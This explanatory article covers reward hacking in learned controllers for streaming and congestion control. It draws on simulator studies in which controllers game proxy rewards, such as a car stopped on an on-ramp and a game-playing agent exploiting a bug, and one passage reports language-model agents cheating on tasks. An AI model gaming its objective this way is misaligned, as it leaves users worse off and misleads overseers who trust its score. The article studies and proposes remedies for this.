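# Reward hacking in learned control systems, and whether adversarial training and self-play reduce it

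## What does a learned network controller do, and what is it rewarded for?

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a system by making repeated decisions and that learned how to make them through training instead of following hand-written rules. On the Internet, such programs choose the picture quality for the next few seconds of a streamed film, how fast a server sends data into a shared network, or how heavily a video-calling app compresses its picture. During training, the program makes many decisions, receives a numerical score after each one, and shifts towards the decisions that score higher. People write the formula for the score as a stand-in for what they want, but it rarely matches exactly. When a controller raises its score in a way that leaves users no better off, or worse off, researchers call this reward hacking. Several proposed remedies are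 called "adversarial", although they change different parts of the training.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is the usual method for training a program to make a sequence of decisions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, reduces the problem to three signals that pass between a learner and its environment, meaning everything outside the learner. The learner observes some information about the environment's state and takes an action. One step later it receives a new observation and a reward, which is always a single number, and the cycle repeats. The learner's policy maps what it observes to the action it takes. A policy often assigns a probability to each possible action, so during training the learner sometimes tries an action it currently rates second best and can discover that it was better.

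Training aims at reward over the long run. The usual measure is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, set it to 0.99 for their streaming controller, Pensieve. At that value, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Counting later rewards matters in networking because a bad decision can look good for several seconds. Their training algorithm estimates how much better or worse each decision turned out than the policy's average from the same situation. It then adjusts the neural network to make the better decisions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

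The reward is the only part of that procedure that reflects what the designers want. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces. It might learn to take pieces and lose the game, so it should be rewarded only for winning. Chess is an easy case, because its rules define winning. For most systems, the designers have a true objective, which is what they or the users want, and a proxy reward, which is the measurable score that training maximises instead. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses R for the true reward and R̃ for the proxy, so a policy π has two returns, J(π, R) and J(π, R̃). Training increases J(π, R̃), but the designers care about J(π, R) and usually have no formula for it.

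### One decision about video quality

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several levels of compression. The player downloads chunks ahead of time into a buffer and plays from there. Adaptive bitrate (ABR) control is the task of choosing the quality of each chunk. If the buffer empties before the next chunk arrives, playback pauses, which engineers call rebuffering.

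Pensieve's test video was split into chunks of about four seconds, each available at six bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. Before each download, the controller receives the throughput and download time of each of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at all six bitrates, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate it chose. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) counts these inputs as 25 numbers. The controller outputs six probabilities, one for each bitrate.

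Suppose the buffer holds five seconds of video and the connection has been delivering 2 megabits per second. A four-second chunk at 2,850 kilobits per second is 11.4 megabits, so it would take 5.7 seconds to arrive and playback would freeze for 0.7 seconds. The 1,850 version would arrive in 3.7 seconds, leaving 1.3 seconds in the buffer, and the new chunk would bring that up to 5.3. The 1,200 version looks worse but would arrive in 2.4 seconds and bring the buffer to 6.6. If throughput halves just as the download starts, the 1,850 chunk takes 7.4 seconds and playback freezes for 2.4, while the 1,200 chunk arrives 0.2 seconds before the buffer runs out. The right choice depends on how much the connection's throughput varies, which the controller can only estimate from recent history, and each choice also sets the buffer level for the next one.

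After each chunk, the controller receives a quality-of-experience (QoE) score as its reward. This score is usually a weighted sum that rises with bitrate and falls with rebuffering and changes in quality.

### One decision about sending rate

Congestion control means deciding how fast a sender puts data into a shared network. Sending too fast makes packets queue at the narrowest link, which raises delay and eventually causes the link to drop packets, while sending too slowly leaves capacity unused. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) stress that a sender typically has no explicit information about the link's capacity, the number of competing senders or the rules those senders follow. It has only the receiver's acknowledgements of the packets that arrived.

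The Aurora controller divides time into short intervals and computes three figures from the acknowledgements in each: how quickly delay is rising or falling, how current delay compares with the lowest the connection has seen, and how many packets it sent for each one acknowledged. Its neural network takes a short history of these figures and outputs one number, a. If a is positive, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025a, so an output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5 per cent. If a is negative, the sender divides its rate by 1 − 0.025a.

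The history helps the policy respond to packet loss. A sender should slow down when packets are lost because a queue is full, but slowing down wastes capacity when the loss has another cause, such as a phone switching between base stations. Jay and colleagues point out that random losses stay the same whatever the sender does, while losses from congestion grow with its sending rate. A policy that sees several intervals can learn to tell them apart.

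Other controllers adjust the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit before it must wait for acknowledgements. One of these is Orca, a learned controller that Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested in *CCLab*. Its neural network periodically resets the window using signals such as round-trip time and loss, while TCP, the Internet's ordinary transport protocol, keeps making small corrections as acknowledgements arrive. Aurora and Orca are both rewarded for throughput and penalized for delay and loss, all measured for a single sender.

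### Why designers write a proxy

The true objective of a streaming service is something like viewer satisfaction, which is hard to optimise directly. *Towards User-level QoE* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes work on this problem at Kuaishou, a short-video platform with some 400 million daily users, and explains the difficulty. Asking viewers for ratings disturbs the viewing. Watch time is easy to log, but it is available only when a session ends or when the platform totals it for the day. It also varies a great deal for individual users and responds weakly to brief events in playback. An ABR controller makes a decision every four seconds, so it learns far more easily from a reward that arrives equally often.

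Even purely technical outcomes take a long time to measure in real traffic. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) ran a public television-streaming site that randomly assigned each session to one of several algorithms. They calculated that a year of accumulated streaming per algorithm would not be enough to detect a 20 per cent improvement in the share of time viewers spend stalled, because networks vary too much and a few very bad sessions dominate the totals. Reinforcement learning has to detect the effects of small changes in behaviour many thousands of times, so feedback this slow is nearly useless for training.

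In congestion control, the true objective includes fairness to the other senders on the link, which is hard to score because a real sender cannot see their rates. A simulator could supply those rates if it included other senders, but Aurora trained alone on its simulated links. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes how designers commonly settle for a proxy that is easier to measure or optimise than what they want.

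Some proxies are much closer to human judgement than others. In *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation*, Khairy, Mittag and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for Microsoft Teams that estimates how much network capacity a call can use, which sets the target bitrates for audio and video. For the audio part of the reward, people rated call recordings from 1 to 5, and the team fitted a model to the ratings. That model required too much computing for a live call, and it needed the raw audio, which raised privacy problems. So the team trained a lighter model to reproduce its scores from measurements such as receiving rate and jitter (unevenness in packet arrival). They built the video part in a similar way, and the reward is a weighted average of the two.

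The controller's reward is the lighter audio model's prediction of the first model's prediction of human ratings. The first model's scores correlate at 0.95 with the human ratings, and the lighter model's scores correlate at 0.97 with the first model's. These correlations are high, but they come from data that predate the controller's training, so they cannot show whether the predictions stay accurate once a controller is trained to raise the score.

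### Why training happens in simulation

A policy has to make bad decisions to learn that they are bad. On a live service those decisions affect real users, which is why Khairy and colleagues regard open-ended experimentation in production as unsafe. Live training is also slow, because the policy can't learn from a download until it finishes. Mao and colleagues' simulator simulates 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes.

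Logs of past sessions are an alternative that is enough for some purposes. Yan and colleagues trained a neural network on logs to predict how long a chunk would take to arrive, and left the choice of bitrate to a conventional planning algorithm. Training a program to make the decisions itself is harder with logs, because they show what followed the chosen bitrate but not what would have followed the other five. The program therefore needs an environment that responds to its choices. Specialised methods, known as offline reinforcement learning, can work around this. Khairy and colleagues used one on about a million recorded call traces, but such methods have to guard against policies that favour actions the logs never cover.

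Most controllers of this kind therefore train on traces, which are recorded or generated sequences of network conditions. Mao and colleagues combined American broadband measurements with recordings from mobile devices on Norwegian buses and trains. They kept traces that averaged under 6 megabits per second and never fell below 0.2 megabits per second, because outside that range the best bitrate is often obvious or no bitrate works well. For each chunk of video, their simulator uses the trace to calculate how long the download would take, subtracts that time from the buffer and adds the new chunk. *ReForge* (2026) still takes its simulation constants from this design. An emulator is more realistic but slower. Chen and colleagues used one called Mahimahi, which sends real packets from real networking software over an artificial link.

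The training environment is simpler than the Internet. Pensieve's simulator lets every download use the full throughput in the trace. On a real connection, a pause in downloading can make TCP start slowly again, so throughput depends partly on the controller's own choices. Mao and colleagues dealt with this by turning off the slow restart at the server. Aurora's simulated links ran at 100 to 500 packets per second with delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds, a small part of the range a sender may encounter. Yan and colleagues judged in 2019 that nobody could yet accurately simulate the diversity of Internet paths.

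A generalisation failure occurs when a controller does badly in conditions unlike those it trained in. Reward hacking is a different fault, though the viewer may see the same frozen picture. It can happen even on the traces the controller trained on, while a generalisation failure can happen even with a perfect reward. The proxy score helps to distinguish the two, though one controller can have both. If the score stays high while users get poor service, the reward is wrong. If the score also collapses when the controller moves to a new network, the training conditions are the first thing to check.

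### Three procedures that share the name "adversarial"

Self-play replaces the weighted reward formula with the outcome of a contest between the policy's own attempts or copies. In *Self-play Reinforcement Learning for Video Transmission* (Huang, Zhang and Sun, 2020), an ABR policy streamed the same video over the same trace 16 times. A rule then compared the attempts in pairs. The attempt with less rebuffering won, or the one with the higher bitrate if rebuffering was about equal. Each attempt's reward was its win rate. In self-competition, a closely related method, an attempt earns reward by beating the policy's own past record.

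Both could in principle reduce reward hacking where the fault lies in the reward's weights, because the designer ranks outcomes instead of deciding how many kilobits one second of stalling is worth. But someone still has to write the rule that picks the winner, and if that rule ignores something users care about, the policy will too. A contest also adds no new network conditions, so it doesn't directly help with generalisation.

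Adversarial traces change the network conditions used in training but not the reward. Chen and colleagues trained a second program whose reward rose when a congestion controller wasted capacity, and let it vary the link's bandwidth within limits. They then mixed the resulting traces into Orca's further training without changing Orca's reward function. This is adversarial training in the narrow sense, in which an opponent picks cases to make the learner fail, and it targets failures to generalise. If Orca's reward function specifies the wrong goal, the extra traces train Orca to pursue that goal on difficult networks as well.

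The third procedure makes the score itself harder to exploit. Part of a proxy reward may come from a video quality metric, a program that predicts how good a picture will look to a person. An opponent searches for videos that the metric rates highly and people rate poorly, and the designers retrain the metric on those examples. This reduces one source of reward hacking, since a controller or a compression program can no longer gain reward through the errors that the retraining removed. The procedure changes only the metric, so it doesn't adjust the weight the designers gave to rebuffering or make the reward account for other people sharing the link if the designers left them out.

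## How can a controller's score rise while its performance falls?

Showing that a controller's score has risen while its performance has fallen requires measuring both. Performance is usually not measured on real networks, so the clearest evidence comes from simulators of other control tasks, where researchers can train a controller on one reward formula and keep a second one to check its performance. Pan and colleagues did this with nine proxy rewards in four simulators, and later studies have reused their tasks.

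### Nine proxies in four simulators

In the traffic simulator, a learned controller drives a few cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a motorway or where four lanes narrow to two and then one. The epidemic simulator models a population using data from Austin, Texas. Each day the controller receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the current stage of social-distancing rules. In the blood glucose simulator, the controller chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

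Pan and colleagues sorted their proxies by what was wrong with them. A proxy with a wrong weight contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions. One with a wrong concept uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as using average speed to stand for the absence of congestion. One with a wrong scope measures too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of many sizes and scored the controllers on the true reward.

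| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weight | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Health cost counts too little | Weight | No |
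| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Weight | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes |

One of the four wrong weights lowered true reward, compared with three of the four wrong concepts. This hints that choosing what to measure matters more than fine-tuning the weights, but nine cases are too few to settle it. The researchers also invented the proxies themselves, so the five failures in nine cases can't be used to estimate how often working engineers get a reward wrong.

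### The car that never merges

One proxy reward replaces commute time with average speed. The controller sets its own car's acceleration based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. When the car merges, it slows the motorway traffic slightly. Small networks learned to merge anyway, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there, which avoided slowing the motorway traffic.

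An invented example shows how stopping a car can raise the average speed while making the average journey longer. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp, each with 1.5 kilometres to go. If the eleventh car merges, everyone travels at 90 kilometres an hour and takes 60 seconds. If it stops, the other ten travel at 108 kilometres an hour and take 50 seconds. The average speed of all eleven, counting the stationary car as zero, rises from 90 to about 98. But once that car has waited ten minutes, the average journey has reached 100 seconds. Speed can't fall below zero, which limits how much one stopped car can lower the average speed, but its journey time can grow without limit.

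Laidlaw and colleagues reran the task and published the true rewards, which are negative because commute time counts as a penalty. A controller that imitated a standard model of human driving scored −2,280. One trained on average speed scored −57,380, a penalty about 25 times as large, and one trained directly on the true reward scored −930. These are medians over five runs. In the simulation, the stopped car also blocked the cars behind it.

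The proxy had looked sound beforehand because higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes in the situations the imitation driver encountered. People hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so data from ordinary driving could not have exposed the flaw.

The size of the collapse may not be typical, because Laidlaw and colleagues were testing a remedy and tuned their training settings partly to make sure that reward hacking would occur without it. Pan and colleagues found more mixed results. They trained networks of various sizes on the speed proxy, and one of the researchers labelled 23 of the networks, seven as clearly problematic and the rest as clearly acceptable.

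### Size, training time and precision

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In the four abrupt cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, usually along with a visible change in behaviour, such as the switch from merging to stopping. Extrapolating from the smaller networks alone would not have predicted these drops.

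A larger network is not always a more capable one, so they varied three other things as a check:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, they trained a controller for longer on the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight. The two rewards rose together at first, and then the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. Network size alone had not exposed this fault.
- **Action resolution.** In traffic, they rounded the controller's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
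- **Quality of information.** In the epidemic task, more widespread testing left the proxy reward similar and lowered the true reward slightly.

The results for action resolution and information are weaker evidence of reward hacking because the controller's score stayed the same while its behavior got worse.

The epidemic result is also harder to judge than the traffic one. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it did well on health and the economy. It failed only because the true reward includes a political cost, which reflects the unrest that strict rules may cause when the public sees few signs of infection. Someone who gave that cost no weight would prefer the larger network.

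The glucose task raises the same difficulty, because one simulator can produce reward hacking in either direction, depending on whose aims the researchers treat as the true objective. Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient with little money, so they made the expected cost of treatment the true objective and health risk the proxy. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two, making health the true objective and using a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin. Training on that proxy lowered the true reward from −72,600 to −599,000.

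A proxy that correlates with the true reward can still lead to reward hacking, so checking the correlation may not catch a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs per controller, once very early in training and once at the controller's highest proxy score. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive early on and somewhat lower later, but reward hacking still occurred. Among the tasks they checked, only the speed proxy in the merging task had a negative correlation.

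### Three routes to a hollow gain

For anyone who has to repair a controller, it helps to sort the causes by where the repair must go.

The reward may lack a term. The epidemic proxy had no term for political cost, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports that, in its version of the task, the controller trained on this proxy keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. When a reward uses the wrong concept or scope, the underlying problem is often a missing term too. Average speed, for instance, does not account for how long a stationary car has been waiting.

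A proxy reward may include a term but give it the wrong weight. One of the traffic proxies penalised lane changes too lightly, and the true reward dropped once the networks were large enough.

The simulator or the grader may be faulty. Pan and colleagues rewarded some Riverraid controllers for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some of these controllers found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continued, so they earned the survival reward without flying anywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues used a toy task with a faulty grader, in which a robot waters tomatoes and every plant looks watered when the robot stands in a sprinkler. Training the robot to make the plants look watered cut the true reward from 5.86 to 2.35.

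*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) likewise lists exploiting bugs separately from optimising poorly chosen metrics. The distinction matters in practice because better weights will not free a stuck plane. Language-model agents still cheat in 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December, found cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest rate. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the tracker's figure for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as 62.8 per cent.

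### Telling reward hacking from a generalisation failure

A car stopped on a ramp could also be the work of a controller that had met unfamiliar traffic and had no useful response to it. To find out, start with a reference controller, such as the hand-written one already in use. Run it and the trained controller under the training conditions, and hold fixed everything that neither of them chooses, such as the arriving traffic or the network trace. Then measure the proxy and the true objective separately for both. With π for the trained policy and π₀ for the reference, the sign of reward hacking is

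J(π, R̃) > J(π₀, R̃) while J(π, R) ≤ J(π₀, R).

In reward hacking, the trained controller has a higher score but is no better at the real job. The formal definition that Laidlaw and colleagues propose makes a similar comparison but requires the trained controller to be strictly worse. If the trained controller is worse on both measures, training has simply failed.

If the controller is ahead on both score and performance, the next step is to repeat the comparison under new conditions. A controller that now falls behind on both has failed to generalise. The stopped car is reward hacking by this test because it appears in the training simulator, where average speed rises but commutes get longer. A controller's actions may lead to situations that nobody has seen before, such as a queue of trapped cars on a ramp, but these don't count as new conditions because its own policy caused them.

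Another way to check the cause of these failures is to change the reward but not the simulator. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this in traffic, epidemic, glucose and gardening simulators by adding a learned correction to each proxy reward. They fitted the correction to comparisons between pairs of runs, one from the controller trained on the current reward and one from a reference controller. Controllers trained on the corrected rewards beat the reference controller in all four tasks. If unfamiliar conditions had caused the original failures, a new reward alone would not have removed them.

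That result has two limitations. The comparisons came from the true reward formula, with some random error, but in a real project people would have to provide them. In the glucose task, longer training on the corrected reward eventually made the controller worse again, which suggests that the correction left some errors in the reward.

Simulator bugs are hard to identify with this test. A controller that depends on a bug will do badly on both measures as soon as it leaves the simulator, which looks just like a generalisation failure. Replaying the same conditions in different software helps to distinguish the two. If a bitrate controller loses its advantage on the same trace when an emulator replaces the simulator, an unfamiliar trace can't be the reason, and the engineers should examine the simulator.

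*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation, in which a deployed agent pursues a goal that conflicts with the one encoded in its training reward. Such an agent's score on the training reward should also fall, so the test classes it as a generalisation failure, even though it can look as purposeful as an agent that is exploiting its reward.

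All of this requires at least occasional measurement of the true objective. Pan and colleagues tried to do without it by comparing each controller with a trusted one that people had already checked. At regular intervals, their detectors calculated how far the two controllers' action probabilities differed in the same situation, and treated large differences as a warning. A detector that guessed at random would rate a problematic controller as more suspicious than an acceptable one 50 per cent of the time. On the merging task with the speed proxy, the three detectors they reported scored between 53 and 71 per cent. Each fell below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks, although the best result, on the bottleneck task, was 89 per cent.

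Another option is to treat the true reward as unknown and train for the worst case. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the true reward could be any function with a given correlation to the proxy, measured over the behaviour of a reference controller. They train the new controller against whichever of these functions gives it the lowest reward. Across five environments, their controllers did better in that worst case than controllers trained with an earlier method from Laidlaw and colleagues, which penalises departures from the reference. The guarantee covers only situations that the reference controller sometimes reaches. Elsewhere, the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be. Ordinary driving almost never produces a car parked permanently on an on-ramp, for example.

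## Why does optimising a proxy harder widen the gap?

A proxy can track the true objective well when training starts and badly when it ends, even though its formula hasn't changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed this among the causes of reward hacking, noting that an objective can look highly correlated with the task until strong optimisation breaks the correlation. Later theory explains why, and part of the explanation is statistical and would apply even without learning.

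### Picking the best score also picks error

Write the proxy score P of a candidate controller as

P = T + E

where T is its true value and E is the error in the score. Suppose T can be 1, 2 or 3 and E can be −2, 0 or +2, with one candidate for each of the nine combinations. The errors average zero. But the top score, 5, belongs to the candidate with T = 3 and E = +2, and the runner-up, with a score of 4, has T = 2 and the same lucky error. It beats a better candidate that has T = 3 and no error. A high score is evidence of high value and also of a flattering error, so anyone who picks from the top of the list gets some of both.

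When the highest-scoring candidate is picked from a longer list, its score tends to overstate its true value by more. Suppose the score is the sum of true value T and error E, which are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. On average, error then accounts for half of the winner's lead over the average candidate. The score overstates the top scorer among 10 candidates by about 1.1 standard deviations of T, and the top scorer among 10,000 by about 2.7. The winner's true value exceeds the average by the same amounts, so in this case harder selection still finds better candidates even as the gap widens.

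Real damage requires a different kind of error. Suppose 99 in 100 candidates have accurate scores, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The remaining one exploits a flaw in the scoring, so it scores 20 but has a true value of 0.

| Candidates compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 16.3 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

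The flaw is equally rare in every row. A search over ten candidates usually misses it, while a search over a thousand almost always finds it. Training a neural network also tests many variations and moves towards those that score higher, although it does not draw them from a list. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the same effect, in which an error that is rare in the starting model may become common in the optimised one.

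How much the gap widens depends largely on how often extreme errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target. With bell-curve errors, the correlation between score and goal falls very slowly as selection tightens. With power-law errors, where huge values are uncommon but not negligible, the correlation can turn negative, and further optimisation then does harm. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful when extreme true values are more common than extreme errors.

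Those results mostly treat the error as unrelated to the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops that assumption and includes a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. That case seems closer to how controllers behave. For example, the car parked on the on-ramp raised average speed by the same action that ruined the average commute.

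*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes a proxy's errors to compression. A score reduces many features of behaviour to one number, so very different behaviours can earn the same reward, and optimisation drifts towards whichever is easiest to produce. *Optimizing the Score* notes that compression alone doesn't prove that hacking must occur, because a single number can still rank behaviours perfectly for a particular task.

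### How rarely two rewards agree everywhere

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how demanding that kind of agreement is. Take a true reward R, a proxy R̃ and a set of policies. The two rewards are hackable over that set if it contains policies π and π′ with

J(π, R̃) > J(π′, R̃) while J(π, R) < J(π′, R).

In words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable. This is trivially true if one reward is constant, so that every policy earns the same, or if both rewards rank all policies identically. The main theorem is that these are the only unhackable cases over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose their actions at random.

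Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. The proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot must either clean or skip each room, this proxy is safe in the strict sense that no plan scores higher than another while being worth less. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also choose at random. A robot that cleans only the attic with probability 0.5, and otherwise cleans nothing, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5, while one that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1.

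The reason is geometric. For every situation s and action a, count how often a policy can expect to take a in s, with later occasions discounted as in the return. Call these visit counts F(s, a). The policy's return is then a plain weighted sum,

J(π, R) = Σ F(s, a) R(s, a),

so each policy is a point in space, each reward is a direction, and the return measures how far the point lies along that direction. If two rewards point in different directions, some step leads forwards along one and backwards along the other. (Exactly opposite rewards conflict at every step.) The stochastic policies fill a solid region, which leaves room to take that step.

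Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restricted set has no volume. Skalse and colleagues show that keeping only near-optimal policies, or only those that nearly always choose the same action, is not enough, because both sets still have volume. A finite set of policies has gaps between its points, and for any such set and any true reward, they prove that some non-constant proxy is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected a small omission in that theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

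Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a repaired reward is unhackable over the smallest useful set of policies, which contains only the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward. This result supports replacing the first with the second, but it does not cover the policies that training produces in between.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A policy with a low proxy score and a high true value makes a pair hackable even if training would never find that policy. So the theorem rules out a blanket guarantee for nearly every proxy, but it doesn't show that any particular training run will go wrong. It also assumes finitely many states and actions, which simplifies the case of a controller that observes continuous quantities such as throughput.

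### Why the true reward often rises first

Training on a flawed proxy often helps at first and then hurts. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with the same picture of policies as points. The points fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, like a cut gem. A policy reaches a face when it completely stops taking some action in some situation, because the action's frequency can't fall below zero.

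Training moves the point roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, this is the proxy's own direction, so every step also raises the true reward if the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is under 90 degrees. When the point reaches a face, it has to turn and move along the surface, where it still gains proxy reward but may lose true reward.

An example with two variables shows how the gap widens. Let the proxy be x + 3y and the true reward −x + 3y, so the two agree about y and disagree about x, and the angle between them is 37 degrees. Training starts at x = y = 0, with y capped at 1 and x at 4. It first climbs in the direction of the proxy. The proxy rises fastest in this stage, and the true reward rises too, because most of the gain comes from y. When y reaches its limit, at x = ⅓, the proxy is 3.3 and the true reward is 2.7. After that, training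 can raise the proxy only by increasing x, which lowers the true reward. At x = 4 the proxy is 7 and the true reward is −1, lower than at the start.

This suggests stopping when gains become shallow. If π₁, π₂, … are the successive policies, with visit counts F₁, F₂, …, Karwowski and colleagues stop at the first step i for which

[J(πᵢ₊₁, R̃) − J(πᵢ, R̃)] / ‖Fᵢ₊₁ − Fᵢ‖ < sin(θ) ‖R̃‖.

The left side is the proxy gained per unit of change in behaviour. The bars denote the length of a vector, and ‖R̃‖ includes only the part of the proxy that a change of policy can affect. In the example, sin(θ) is 0.6 and ‖R̃‖ is 3.16, so the threshold is 1.9. The gain per unit falls from 3.16 to 1 when y reaches its limit, so the rule stops training at that point. The designer needs an upper bound on θ but doesn't have to measure the true reward during training.

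The researchers tested this on small artificial problems, such as grids and branching trees, with random pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for streaming or congestion control. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the type of problem. This is because it halts as soon as any reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If a designer guesses too small a θ, the rule may give no protection.

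*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also concludes that an agent with limited enough capabilities can still improve on the status quo using a modest proxy.

### Charging for unfamiliar behaviour

For a realistic controller, nobody knows θ and there are too many visit counts to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues work with the correlation r between proxy and true reward, measured over the situations and actions that a reference policy π₀ visits. They argue that designers choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour, so the correlation holds for that behaviour. It can fail once optimisation moves the policy away from it, as with the parked car.

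Their theorem puts a price on that movement. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the learned policy π spends taking action a in situation s, and let μ₀(s, a) be the same share for π₀. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under π₀, and let J now mean the average reward per step. Then

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ ≥ (1/r) { [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) }

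where χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1.

The left side is the true improvement over the reference. The right side increases with the proxy improvement and decreases as χ² (chi-squared) grows. χ² is zero when both policies divide their time identically, and it grows quickly when the learned policy spends much of its time on something the reference seldom does. If the share of time in one kind of situation rises from 40 to 50 per cent and all other shares shrink in proportion, χ² is 0.04. If the share rises from 1 to 50 per cent, χ² is about 24. With r = 0.8, the proxy must improve by 0.12 standard deviations in the first case, and by about 3 in the second, before the bound guarantees any true improvement. The theorem doesn't apply to a policy that does something the reference never does.

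In training, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second neural network estimates χ² by learning to tell the two policies' visits apart. Language model training usually penalises changes in action probabilities instead, which can miss small changes that add up. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each decision barely alters the action probabilities, but over time it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

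The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

| Controller | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

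Without a penalty, training on the proxy left all four controllers below the reference. The penalty on visits put all four above it, although the epidemic controller achieved little of the possible improvement. These are best-case figures, because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues object that nobody can choose the strength that way when the true reward is unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some systems the bound never rises above zero even though a better policy exists, so the penalty can prevent harm there without securing any gain.

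Liu and colleagues, whose method trains against the worst true reward compatible with r, derive a sharper bound. Rescale the proxy so that under the reference policy it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let p be the learned policy's average proxy reward. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward, the improvement is at least

r p − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − p²).

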